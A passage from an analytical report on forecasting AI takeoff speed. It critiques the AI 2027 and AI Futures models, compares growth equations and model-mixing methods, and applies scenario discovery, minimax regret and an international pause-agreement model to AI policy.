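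The choice of metric also matters. Final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the compute used, have doubled about every 15 months since 2023 and show no acceleration. The 95% interval for the measured rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 index points per doubling, which includes the value of about 8 that Kokotajlo was already using. The measurement is a reason to shift the distribution towards faster takeoffs, but 88% is too high as an overall probability, because it holds only if the central estimate and every assumption are correct.

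Jaffe and Sherburn also put their rate into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who had left research taste to later work. In that model, a fully automated company's software progress sustains itself if the return to researcher quality exceeds about 0.21, and Cunningham's team estimates that return at 0.15 to 0.3. The result then depends on what share of the research budget still goes to people. If that share is a third, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the estimated range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

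## When the models themselves disagree

A simulation's interval covers only the uncertainty that its equations allow for. If the equations are wrong, the true outcome can fall well outside an interval that the modeller calculated correctly. The AI Futures Project has forecast the automation of coding with two successive models, and switching models changed its forecast more than the new data did.

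### A curve that had to reach infinity

The model behind *AI 2027* forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder, the milestone just beyond AC. In the simpler of its two versions, each forecaster chose the time horizon a superhuman coder would need at an 80% success rate, and the model calculated when AI would reach it. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Eli Lifland chose ten years. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model's equations and code.

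Much of the critique concerned one curve, to which both forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40%. The time horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

t = 4.5 · (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so t never exceeds 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, whatever its starting value. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would have needed about 36 extra doublings, but Jurkovic's threshold would have moved only from month 29 to month 45. When a Reddit user tried this in the full simulation, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

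The simulation drew the first doubling time from a distribution but fixed the 10% at a single value. The table shows the results for other values, assuming 167 working hours in a month and excluding any speed-up from AI's own contribution to research.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | Never |
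| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

At 10%, Lifland's threshold is reached less than eight months after Jurkovic's, although it is 80 times as high. The dates on the curve therefore show little of their disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs.

METR's 11 data points do not determine the shape of the time-horizon curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three free parameters, and both matched the data about equally well. One reaches infinity before 2030, while the other gives a time horizon of a few months in 2030.

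The forecasters preferred a more complicated version, which began with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. They put the best human's score at 1.5 and fitted an S-curve to AI scores, assuming a ceiling of 2.0. They reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar dates. But all of these ceilings are above the target, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached it. The simulation also did not use the fitted date. It used dates that the forecasters chose by judgement, though Lifland said that the fit had informed those choices.

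Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and accepted several corrections. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent typical runs of the model. They also dropped an argument that companies now release models sooner after training, because titotal had shown that earlier releases would make progress look faster than it was. An update Lifland posted shortly before the critique already included a range for the 10%. Its median dates were 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

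Lifland and Kokotajlo still defended an accelerating curve. They argued that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point. They also thought that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. titotal doubted this, partly because AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Even if Lifland and Kokotajlo are right, their argument supports only the claim that the horizon eventually becomes infinite, not that it does so in 45 months. They conceded that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary, and estimated that without any built-in acceleration the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much lower but still above 10%.

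### What the rebuilt model changed

In December 2025 the group replaced the model, and its median for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. With Lifland's median inputs, the accelerating version of the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031.

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding fully | 2 years |
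| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years came directly from new measurements of time horizons, which had grown more slowly than Lifland's old median estimate. Most of the rest came from changing the equations or reconsidering the inputs. The probability of a superhuman coder arriving before the old model's median date fell from 50% in the old model to 9% in the new one.

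Part of the two-year delay in the table came from fixing a bug, and another part came from dropping an assumption the group had not noticed it was making. In the old model, a permanent boost to research permanently raised the growth rate of software, as if new ideas never became harder to find. In the growth equation, that rate is E^λ / A^β. If AI doubles research effort once and effort otherwise keeps growing as before, software improves faster for a while, but the rise in A then pulls the growth rate back to its old level, leaving a one-off gain of r doublings. With r at 1.2 and software doubling every three months, that gain is worth less than four months of progress.

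The old model already mixed different curves for the time horizon, dividing its runs among exponential, faster-than-exponential and slower-than-exponential growth. But every curve used the same flawed calculation of how much AI would speed up research, so mixing them could not correct the error.

### How far labour can replace compute

Models of takeoff itself differ most over what happens when AI labour becomes abundant but compute does not. Forethought's model lets enough labour make progress arbitrarily fast, while the AI Futures Model does not. Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research effort is

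R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is labour and K is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows 900-fold, as it does at the start of Forethought's model.

| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 151 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

The equal weights of one half are illustrative, and the threshold at σ = 1 does not depend on them. When σ is below 1, scarce compute limits progress even with infinitely many researchers. A modeller who fixes σ at 1 will not find this limit, however much they vary the other parameters.

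Researchers have little evidence about σ. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute at AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. The ideal experiment would randomly assign amounts of labour and compute to research teams, but it would be expensive. A cheaper alternative would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

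Extra labour can have a limited effect even in a model that leaves out experiment compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. More efficient software provides more AI labour, but that labour still can't do tasks beyond its ability. More capable software can do new tasks, but a fixed stock of chips then has to cover all of them. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Each has its own returns to research, and the lower of the two determines whether growth accelerates.

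Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both central estimates are above 1, but only 49% of the simulation's draws accelerate, because one low value is enough to stop the loop. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Learning efficiency's growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. This ranking applies only within the model. If experiment compute is the bottleneck, better data on efficiency would remove much less of the uncertainty.

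### Retraining and deployment delays

A better training algorithm does not help with research until a company has trained a model with it. Forethought assumed that training runs would get shorter as progress sped up, and its results barely changed. In August 2026, AI Futures Project instead began to simulate the leading model's training run, which made takeoffs in its forecasts somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, noted that the group had overlooked this step until recently and might be missing similar ones.

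A fixed delay has a much larger effect in theory. Li and colleagues suppose that every improvement takes a time D to reach the AI workforce, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the software available today:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · (k · A(t−D))^λ

If B stands for A^β, today's A cancels out and the equation becomes

dB/dt = C · B(t−D)^r, with C = βck^λ

During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on software that existed before the start, so B grows by a finite amount. That growth determines the right-hand side for the next D months, so B again grows by a finite amount, and the same holds for every later period. B therefore cannot reach infinity in finite time, however high r is and however short the delay.

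The first worked example starts at a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, software becomes 1,000 times better after 15.5 months, and the equation reaches infinity a month later. With a three-month delay and no earlier improvements still waiting for deployment, the same gain takes about 33 months. In that case, software has doubled about 2 times by the end of the first year, 6 times by the end of the second and 12 times by the end of the third.

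Growth still accelerates without limit in the delayed model. Eventually the number of doublings itself doubles every 6.4 months, which is far faster than exponential growth. A deployment delay would therefore give a government more time but would not prevent a takeoff.

The theorem assumes that the delay applies to all AI labour. Some improvements, such as more efficient code for running existing models, can take effect almost immediately. The delay might also shrink as AI gets better at training and deploying its successors. In either case, the proof no longer rules out an infinity.

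### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues look for a condition that researchers can check before AI does all the research. They ask whether progress would accelerate if human labour and compute stopped growing, and find that it would if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. The return to research compares growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this factor is about 1. The team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and treats each extra point as the same proportional gain, which puts the effect of software on capability at about 6.5. The effect of capability on research effort must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15,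 so one extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

The team estimates the actual effect at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9% figure. The product of the three factors is then 0.56. For the product to reach 1, the gain over those 16 points would have to be nearly twelvefold.

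Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes the conclusion safer. But the average over 16 points could hide a much larger effect for the latest models.

The estimate of software progress matters just as much. The paper also cites an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% is enough. Any software growth above about sevenfold a year would change the conclusion. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported speed-ups of only 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over the 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

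The calibration also treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, so that capability depends on A · T, where T is training compute. An appendix to the paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is capability, and better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T. If A and T have always been equal, both formulas give C = T² for every year in the record, and past data could not distinguish them. If compute now stops growing and algorithms become 1,000 times better, capability rises 1,000-fold under A · T but does not rise under the alternative. The true relationship is probably somewhere in between, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence conclusive that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones.

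An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI may become very good at problems with answers that are easy to check, including many in AI research, without improving nearly as fast at other work. Even within AI research, gains can run out. If a training run needs two equally costly processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. A model that represents capability as a single number would miss both possibilities, and could forecast ASI where a more detailed model would forecast a brief spurt of progress.

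### Mixing models

The estimated chances that the software loop can sustain itself look fairly consistent across models, but they are probabilities of different events. Forethought's figure is 58% and assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli's is 49% and assumes that AI never does quite all the tasks. The AI Futures Model gives 38% with Lifland's December 2025 inputs and 51% with Kokotajlo's August 2026 ones, and both figures cover only loops that research taste can sustain alone. An average of the four would therefore not be the probability of any one event.

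Another, less interesting reason the figures are similar is that any model with a central estimate near its threshold and wide uncertainty on both sides will give a probability near one half.

Forecasters can combine models properly if each one gives a distribution for the same event. The usual method is a weighted mixture:

P(event) = w₁ · P₁(event) + w₂ · P₂(event) + …

Each P is one model's probability, and the weights w add up to 1. If one model gives a 60% chance of a takeoff lasting under a year and another gives 5%, the mixture gives 32.5% with equal weights and 49% with a weight of 80% on the first model. In this example, the choice of weights matters more than most of the parameters inside either model.

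In principle, the data can set the weights. A forecaster starts with a weight for each model, multiplies it by the probability the model assigned to what then happened, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Models that predicted poorly lose weight. But this works only if the models' predictions differ for the data already observed. titotal's two curves fit the past almost equally well, so the data would leave their weights almost unchanged, even though one of them reaches infinity before 2030.

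Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the forecaster still has to decide what counts as a separate model. If three versions of the AI Futures Model were weighted equally with one model from Forethought and one from Tadepalli, AI Futures Project would get 60% of the total. If the three versions counted as one, its share would be a third. Gregory Lewis, commenting on titotal's critique, suggested that anyone using such models should include a wide range, with some in which progress slows or stalls, and give the *AI 2027* model very little weight. That would guard against shared optimism, but the low weight would still depend on his judgement.

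### Three anchors in one model

The original AI Futures Model used only time horizons to set the level of capability that AC requires. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does, so in its August 2026 update the AI Futures Project added two other methods of setting that level and adopted a mixture of all three.

One of these uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that the excess doubles every five months, and that AC requires an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If today's uplift were only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, it would take about 44 months.

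The other new anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extrapolate this relationship and guess a company's revenue when it first builds an AC. Each forecaster then weights the three anchors. As a group, they give coding uplift the most weight, because the level that corresponds to AC is clearer and the trend is closer to exponential. These are good reasons to prefer it, but they don't determine whether its weight should be 50% or 80%.

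With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave nearly the same date for AC. He was struck by this and became somewhat more confident in his forecast. He said he had not worked out the answers in his head while choosing the inputs.

The three results are far from independent, however. Each anchor sets only the endpoint, and the same model then calculates how quickly AI reaches it, using the same projections of compute and staff and the same feedback from AI to research. If AI progress slows because compute runs short, all three dates will be too early. One person also chose all the thresholds, and data from Anthropic inform both his estimate of uplift and the revenue trend. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift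 inputs.

Suppose each anchor's date has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 24 months. The average of three dates then has a typical error of 14 months if the errors are independent, but 22 months if they have a correlation of 0.8, so the extra anchors add very little. Correlation also makes the three dates more likely to agree when all of them are wrong, because it reduces the typical gap between two dates from 34 months to 15.

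Revenue and time horizons are separate measurements that could have implied very different dates. Their agreement suggests that Kokotajlo's thresholds are consistent with each other, but it provides little evidence about whether the growth model is right. A much better test would be for another team to choose thresholds for a different growth model.

### Adjusting the result by judgement

Forecasters also correct for what their models leave out. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a 43% chance of going from AC to ASI within three years, and he raised this to 60%. He raised the chance of a takeoff in under one year only from 26% to 30%. His main reason was that the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and building hardware, which takes longer to have an effect than better software does. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research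 that needs less compute.

He moved his median for the arrival of AC in the opposite direction, from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. His forecast had also been later than the old model's, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder when his own median was 2030. By the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. This supports his judgement, although it is only one case and nobody yet knows the true date.

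Halstead made his adjustments by explicit rules. He measured takeoff from AC to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each run of the model, he drew a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability, to stand in for the missing hardware feedback. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence.

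Suppose that the model originally gives the following chances, with the 12% in its first row made up of takeoffs shorter than six months.

| Length of takeoff | Before the adjustment | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Under six months | 12% | 9% |
| Two years or less | 40% | 55% |
| Five years or less | 60% | 80% |
| Ten years or less | 70% | 92.5% |

The maximum of two years applies to a quarter of runs, so it moves a quarter of the remaining 60%, or 15% of takeoffs, to exactly two years. That spike is unrealistic, but a reader who thinks chip factories will take longer to automate can change the rule and recalculate the table. Lifland gave reasons for raising 43% to 60% but no calculation, so a reader can only accept the adjustment or replace it with another guess.

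Both men had to guess the net effect of omitted factors, including hardware feedback, which would speed up takeoff, and bottlenecks, which would slow it down. Lifland thought that correcting unknown mistakes would, on average, point to a slower takeoff, but he gave more weight to the reasons for a faster one. Someone with the same model and the opposite judgement could reasonably have lowered the 43%.

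### Using a flawed model

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the *AI 2027* model as probably the least bad one available. Publishing it let others see where their dates came from and find mistakes, as titotal did. Building it also changed their minds. According to Lifland, it was a significant reason why Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. If so, the model did more than illustrate what Kokotajlo already believed.

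One reader replied that forecasts should not be judged only against one another, since the best available model can still be too poor to use. Another cited cases where formal models had done harm. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. The paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* helped politicians justify austerity in the 2010s, until other economists found that a spreadsheet error had left several countries out of an average. In both cases, the numbers made a weak argument look stronger.

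titotal objected most to people basing major life decisions on the model, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and do not backfire if the forecast is badly wrong. Supporters of modelling answered that nobody can choose such plans without at least a vague idea of which futures are likely, and that intuition is a model too, only harder to inspect.

How much the dispute matters depends on the decision. Lifland's updated model put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%. Without the accelerating curve, the chance was much lower, though still above 10%. An AI company deciding whether to protect its models against theft might act even at 10%. Someone who would abandon a long degree only if the chance were above 30% would have needed to know whether the curve was right.

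## Comparing pathways and choosing policies across them

Governments and companies have to act before modellers settle these disputes. They need to know whether two forecasts really describe different takeoffs, and which policies would still work if the less likely one came true.

### What makes two paths comparable

Two estimates of takeoff length are comparable only if they use the same milestones, the same measure of speed and the same assumed conditions. Published estimates often differ on all three.

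| Work | Start | What it measures | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's simulation | AI that replaces each researcher with 30 copies at 30 times human speed | Years of progress within one year | Fixed |
| Takeoff model behind *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | Time to ASI | Fixed |
| AI Futures Model | AC | Time to ASI | Growing |
| Halstead's August 2026 forecast | AC | Time to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Growing |

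A superhuman coder is harder to build than an AC, and ASI is harder to build than AI that matches top experts. Suppose an AC arrives in January, a superhuman coder in April, expert-level AI the following January and ASI six months later. The takeoff lasts 12 months by Halstead's definition, which runs from the AC to expert-level AI. It lasts 15 months by the definition behind *AI 2027*, which runs from the superhuman coder to ASI, and 18 months by the AI Futures Model's definition, which runs from the AC to ASI.

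Conditions are easier to overlook because they rarely appear next to the number. Forethought's simulation, for example, leaves out any pause for people to try to understand what the AI is doing, check that it is safe or assess legal risks.

Since August 2026, AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group admitted it had not been clear about this before. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the authors assumed there would be none. Its August dates could therefore differ from its earlier ones partly because the question changed.

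An unconditional forecast has to cover futures with and without a slowdown:

P(AC by 2030) = P(no slowdown) × P(AC by 2030, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(AC by 2030, given a slowdown)

Lifland's August median for AC was January 2030, so his conditional probability of AC by that date is 50%. Suppose a slowdown has a 40% chance of happening and would leave only a 10% chance of AC by then. The unconditional probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. A forecaster who published 34% without stating conditions would look more sceptical than Lifland but could agree with him on every technical question. A forecaster who held the same view of slowdowns but published an unconditional 50% would need a conditional probability of 77%.

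The conversion gets harder if governments mostly intervene when AI is advancing fast. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely on technical grounds, and governments would slow down 60% of the fast ones and 10% of the slow ones. If a forecaster assumes that governments never intervene, half of all takeoffs are fast. But among the futures in which governments happen not to intervene, only 31% are fast, because governments have slowed down most of the fast takeoffs. AI Futures Project's wording fits the 50% figure better, since the group wants to know what is technically feasible. A prediction market that cancelled its bets after any slowdown would estimate the 31% figure.

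### Placing a scenario in a distribution

An analyst can place a scenario in a model's distribution even if the scenario has no assigned probability. The analyst takes a quantity that both specify, such as the time between two milestones, and calculates the share of the model's runs that are at least as fast as the scenario.

Forethought gives about a 20% chance to a takeoff faster than the median of the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Model gives a 38% chance to one at least as fast. Growing compute helps some of the AI Futures Model's runs with weaker feedback loops reach ASI just as quickly, so the two results do not show that AI Futures Project is twice as confident as Forethought in a strong feedback loop.

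The starting points are at least similar, since Forethought thinks the AI in its simulation is probably closer to a superhuman coder than to a superhuman researcher. But Forethought describes its 20% as the result of a rough calculation, and it measures years of progress, whereas AI Futures Project measures the time taken to reach ASI. A run could make ten years of progress in 13 months and still fall short of ASI.

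Neither percentage is the probability of the story in *AI 2027*, because a takeoff as fast as the model's median could begin in 2035, in a different country, or with AI systems that remain under human control. To estimate how likely more of the story is, an analyst has to count the runs that match several of its features at once.

### Filtering the runs

Filtering means keeping only the runs that meet some condition and recalculating the results from those. For example, 17% of Lifland's December 2025 runs accelerate at least as strongly as the model behind *AI 2027*, but among the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%.

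Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 runs reach a superhuman coder in 2027, and about 350 of those also accelerate strongly. A path with both features then has a probability of about 3.5%, although 10% of all runs have the first feature and 17% have the second. Those 350 runs are about 21% of the 1,700 that accelerate strongly, so learning that a run accelerates strongly raises the probability that it reached a superhuman coder in 2027 from 10% to about 21%.

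Each further condition leaves fewer runs. With 1,000 runs, the 35% estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the analyst kept only the runs that start in one particular month, and 80 remained, the standard error would be more than five points. Keeping only the runs that match every detail of a scenario would soon leave none.

Halstead used a gentler version in August 2026. His model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he thought too confident, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He then reweighted the runs to match, so that each run with AC before 2030 counts as about 0.86 of a run (60/70) and each run with AC after January 2035 counts roughly double. He also applied his random maximum and minimum takeoff lengths to the runs. Because the reweighting changes only how much each run counts, his forecast of later milestones depends more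 on the adjusted runs in which AC arrives late.

Both techniques depend on how the modellers chose to link the inputs, including the correlations that help make early takeoffs fast in this model. If the extra compute available later makes late takeoffs extremely fast instead, as Kokotajlo suspects it might, filtering misrepresents both early and late runs. In that case, a government that relaxed when 2027 passed without a superhuman coder would be doing so as the danger of a very fast takeoff grew.

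### Finding where a policy fails

Planners usually write scenarios first and then test policies on them, whereas scenario discovery starts with the policy. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes scenario discovery as a method that defines scenarios as sets of futures in which a policy fails to meet its goals. Each scenario is a range of conditions, and planners can add a story to it later.

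Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert set out a widely used version of scenario discovery in 2010. The analyst runs a model many times with different inputs and marks the runs in which the policy fails. An algorithm then searches for a "box", a combination of input ranges that contains many failures and few successes. It starts with the full range of every input and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one edge, choosing cuts that raise the share of failures among the remaining runs.

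Two measures describe how good a box is:

- coverage = failures inside the box / all failures
- density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

Raising density usually lowers coverage. EMA Workbench's software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows this by reanalyzing Bryant and Lempert's data from an energy model with nine inputs, such as the supply of plant material for fuel. Of 882 runs, 89 are cases of interest. The algorithm's tightest box has a density of 100%, but it contains only 45 of the 89 cases and restricts six inputs, which makes it hard to explain. A looser box restricts three inputs and contains 68 of the 89 cases (76% coverage) among its 95 runs (72% density). The algorithm found no acceptable second box for the remaining 21 cases, so a planner who prepared only for the first box would miss about a quarter of the cases of interest.

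The growth equation gives a takeoff example that needs no simulation. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place, starting when AI takes over all AI research, and the plan fails if the equation reaches infinity sooner. Let ε range evenly from 0 to 0.78, as before, and let the initial doubling time, d, range evenly from 2 to 8 months. The explosion time is d/(ε · ln 2), so the plan fails when ε is greater than 0.12 × d, which happens in 26% of cases.

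| Box | Share of all cases | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε above 0.4 | 49% | 91% | 48% |
| ε above 0.35 and d below 5 months | 28% | 85% | 80% |
| ε above 0.4 and d below 4 months | 16% | 61% | 96% |

The middle box is probably the most useful. It describes a takeoff that starts fast and accelerates strongly, and it misses only 15% of the failures. No box fits perfectly, because the boundary between success and failure is a sloping line, and each edge of a box is a fixed limit on a single input. The ratio ε/d would separate the cases exactly, but the algorithm would not find it unless the analyst included it as an input.

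Bryant writes in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that the purpose of finding such conditions is to let decision-makers hedge against them. In the example, one hedge is to do half of the work in advance, so that the plan needs only six months after full automation. It then fails in 4% of cases instead of 26%.

### Regret across takeoff speeds

Scenario discovery is part of robust decision making, an approach that Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They designed it for "deep uncertainty", in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of different outcomes. Takeoff forecasts have all three problems.

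Lempert and colleagues look for near-term actions that would serve long-term interests in many possible futures, rather than trying to predict the future. Analysts list the available policies, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them. In a takeoff study, these relationships would include the growth equation and a model with a deployment delay. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of combinations, and analysts look for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of them. The best policy for a single forecast may do very badly if that forecast is wrong.

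Regret is one way to define "reasonably well" precisely. The following table gives invented losses for three policies. Each loss combines the cost of the policy with the harm from the takeoff, so lower numbers are better.

| Policy | Takeoff under 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for clear evidence | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Build safeguards now | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Restrict training now | 20 | 40 | 60 |

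Waiting is disastrous in a fast takeoff but causes no loss in a slow one. Restrictions limit the damage in a fast takeoff, but in a slow one they hold back useful AI for years. A policy's regret in each scenario is its loss minus the lowest loss in that column. In a fast takeoff, for example, waiting has a regret of 100 − 20 = 80.

The expected loss also requires probabilities. Lifland's December 2025 inputs gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year, 17% for one to three years and 57% for longer. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, he put the chances at 30%, 30% and 40%.

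| Policy | Regret: under 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years | Largest regret | Expected loss, model | Expected loss, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 31.1 | 39 |
| Safeguards | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 33.5 | 33 |
| Restrict | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 46.2 | 42 |

The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is to build safeguards. An expected-value planner would wait if they trusted the model but build safeguards if they trusted Lifland's judgement. Lifland's two forecasts therefore lead to different expected-value policies, while the minimax-regret choice is the same under both.

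If the model's probabilities were right, however, choosing safeguards for this stability would cost 2.4 more than waiting on average. The minimax-regret rule also ignores how likely the worst case is, so it would still recommend safeguards even if the chance of a fast takeoff were one in a thousand. For a government that accepted that probability, the rule's recommendation would be a poor reason to fund safeguards.

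Lempert and colleagues found that robust strategies are often adaptive, changing as new information arrives. Suppose a fourth policy makes cheap preparations and imposes restrictions only if progress visibly accelerates. Its losses might be 40 in a fast takeoff, 25 in a medium one and 10 in a slow one. Its largest regret would be 20, lower than that of any other policy. But if the signs came too late and the loss in a fast takeoff rose to 60, its largest regret would be 40, and building safeguards at once would again be the better choice.

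### An agreement under two takeoff lengths

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long an agreement to pause AI development could last. The paper models two rival countries and compares policies across two takeoff lengths. The takeoff from AC to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed in the main case and 36 in the slow one.

The follower starts six months behind the leading country. It advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

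Under the agreement, both countries stop making their AI more capable, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later would therefore progress faster. If the follower started one on the first day, it would catch up in 12 months. If it started after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The leader would have that long to discover the programme and respond.

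Gan then calculates whether enough monitoring to prevent cheating is worth its cost. In his example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors have a probability q of exposing the cheating in time, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q

This falls to 2.5 when q is 32%. Reaching 32% requires more intensive monitoring as the response time shortens. Each country gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's assumed price, monitoring uses up that gain once the response time drops to 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause.

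| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Last month in which both would cooperate | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Same, if both also do equal safety research | 25.5 | 31.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if both race | 80% | 87% |
| If only the leader pauses, at the best time | 29% | 49% |
| If both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| If both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

In both columns, a joint pause has a lower catastrophe risk than a pause by the leader, which has a lower risk than a race. A planner who cared only about this risk would therefore not need to know which takeoff length is more likely. The length matters more for the terms of the agreement. In the slow case, most of the risk left after a 36-month pause comes from the follower, which does less safety research. Requiring equal safety research cuts that risk from 10.3% to 1.5%, compared with 2.3% to 1.6% in the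 18-month case. A negotiator unsure about takeoff speed would have good reason to ask for this requirement.

The last month of cooperation barely changes, partly because Gan keeps the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and compute growth the same in both cases. If a slower takeoff also gave the follower more time to copy, or came with slower compute growth, the date could change considerably.

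Other assumptions matter much more than takeoff length. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling the price rules out an agreement from the start. At the original price, the countries would abandon a 36-month pause about halfway through. Achieving the low risks in the bottom row therefore requires cheaper monitoring or better terms.

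The risk figures also assume that the first country to complete its takeoff somehow ends the danger from the other. If the second country's takeoff continues, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause rises from 7% to 79%. Gan describes his inputs as illustrative. Governments cannot use them to predict how long a real agreement would last, but they suggest that research on monitoring would help negotiators more than a better estimate of takeoff length.

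### How the choice of cases brings probabilities back

A critic can object that robust decision making still relies on probabilities without stating them, because analysts have to choose which cases to include and will normally leave out those that seem too unlikely.

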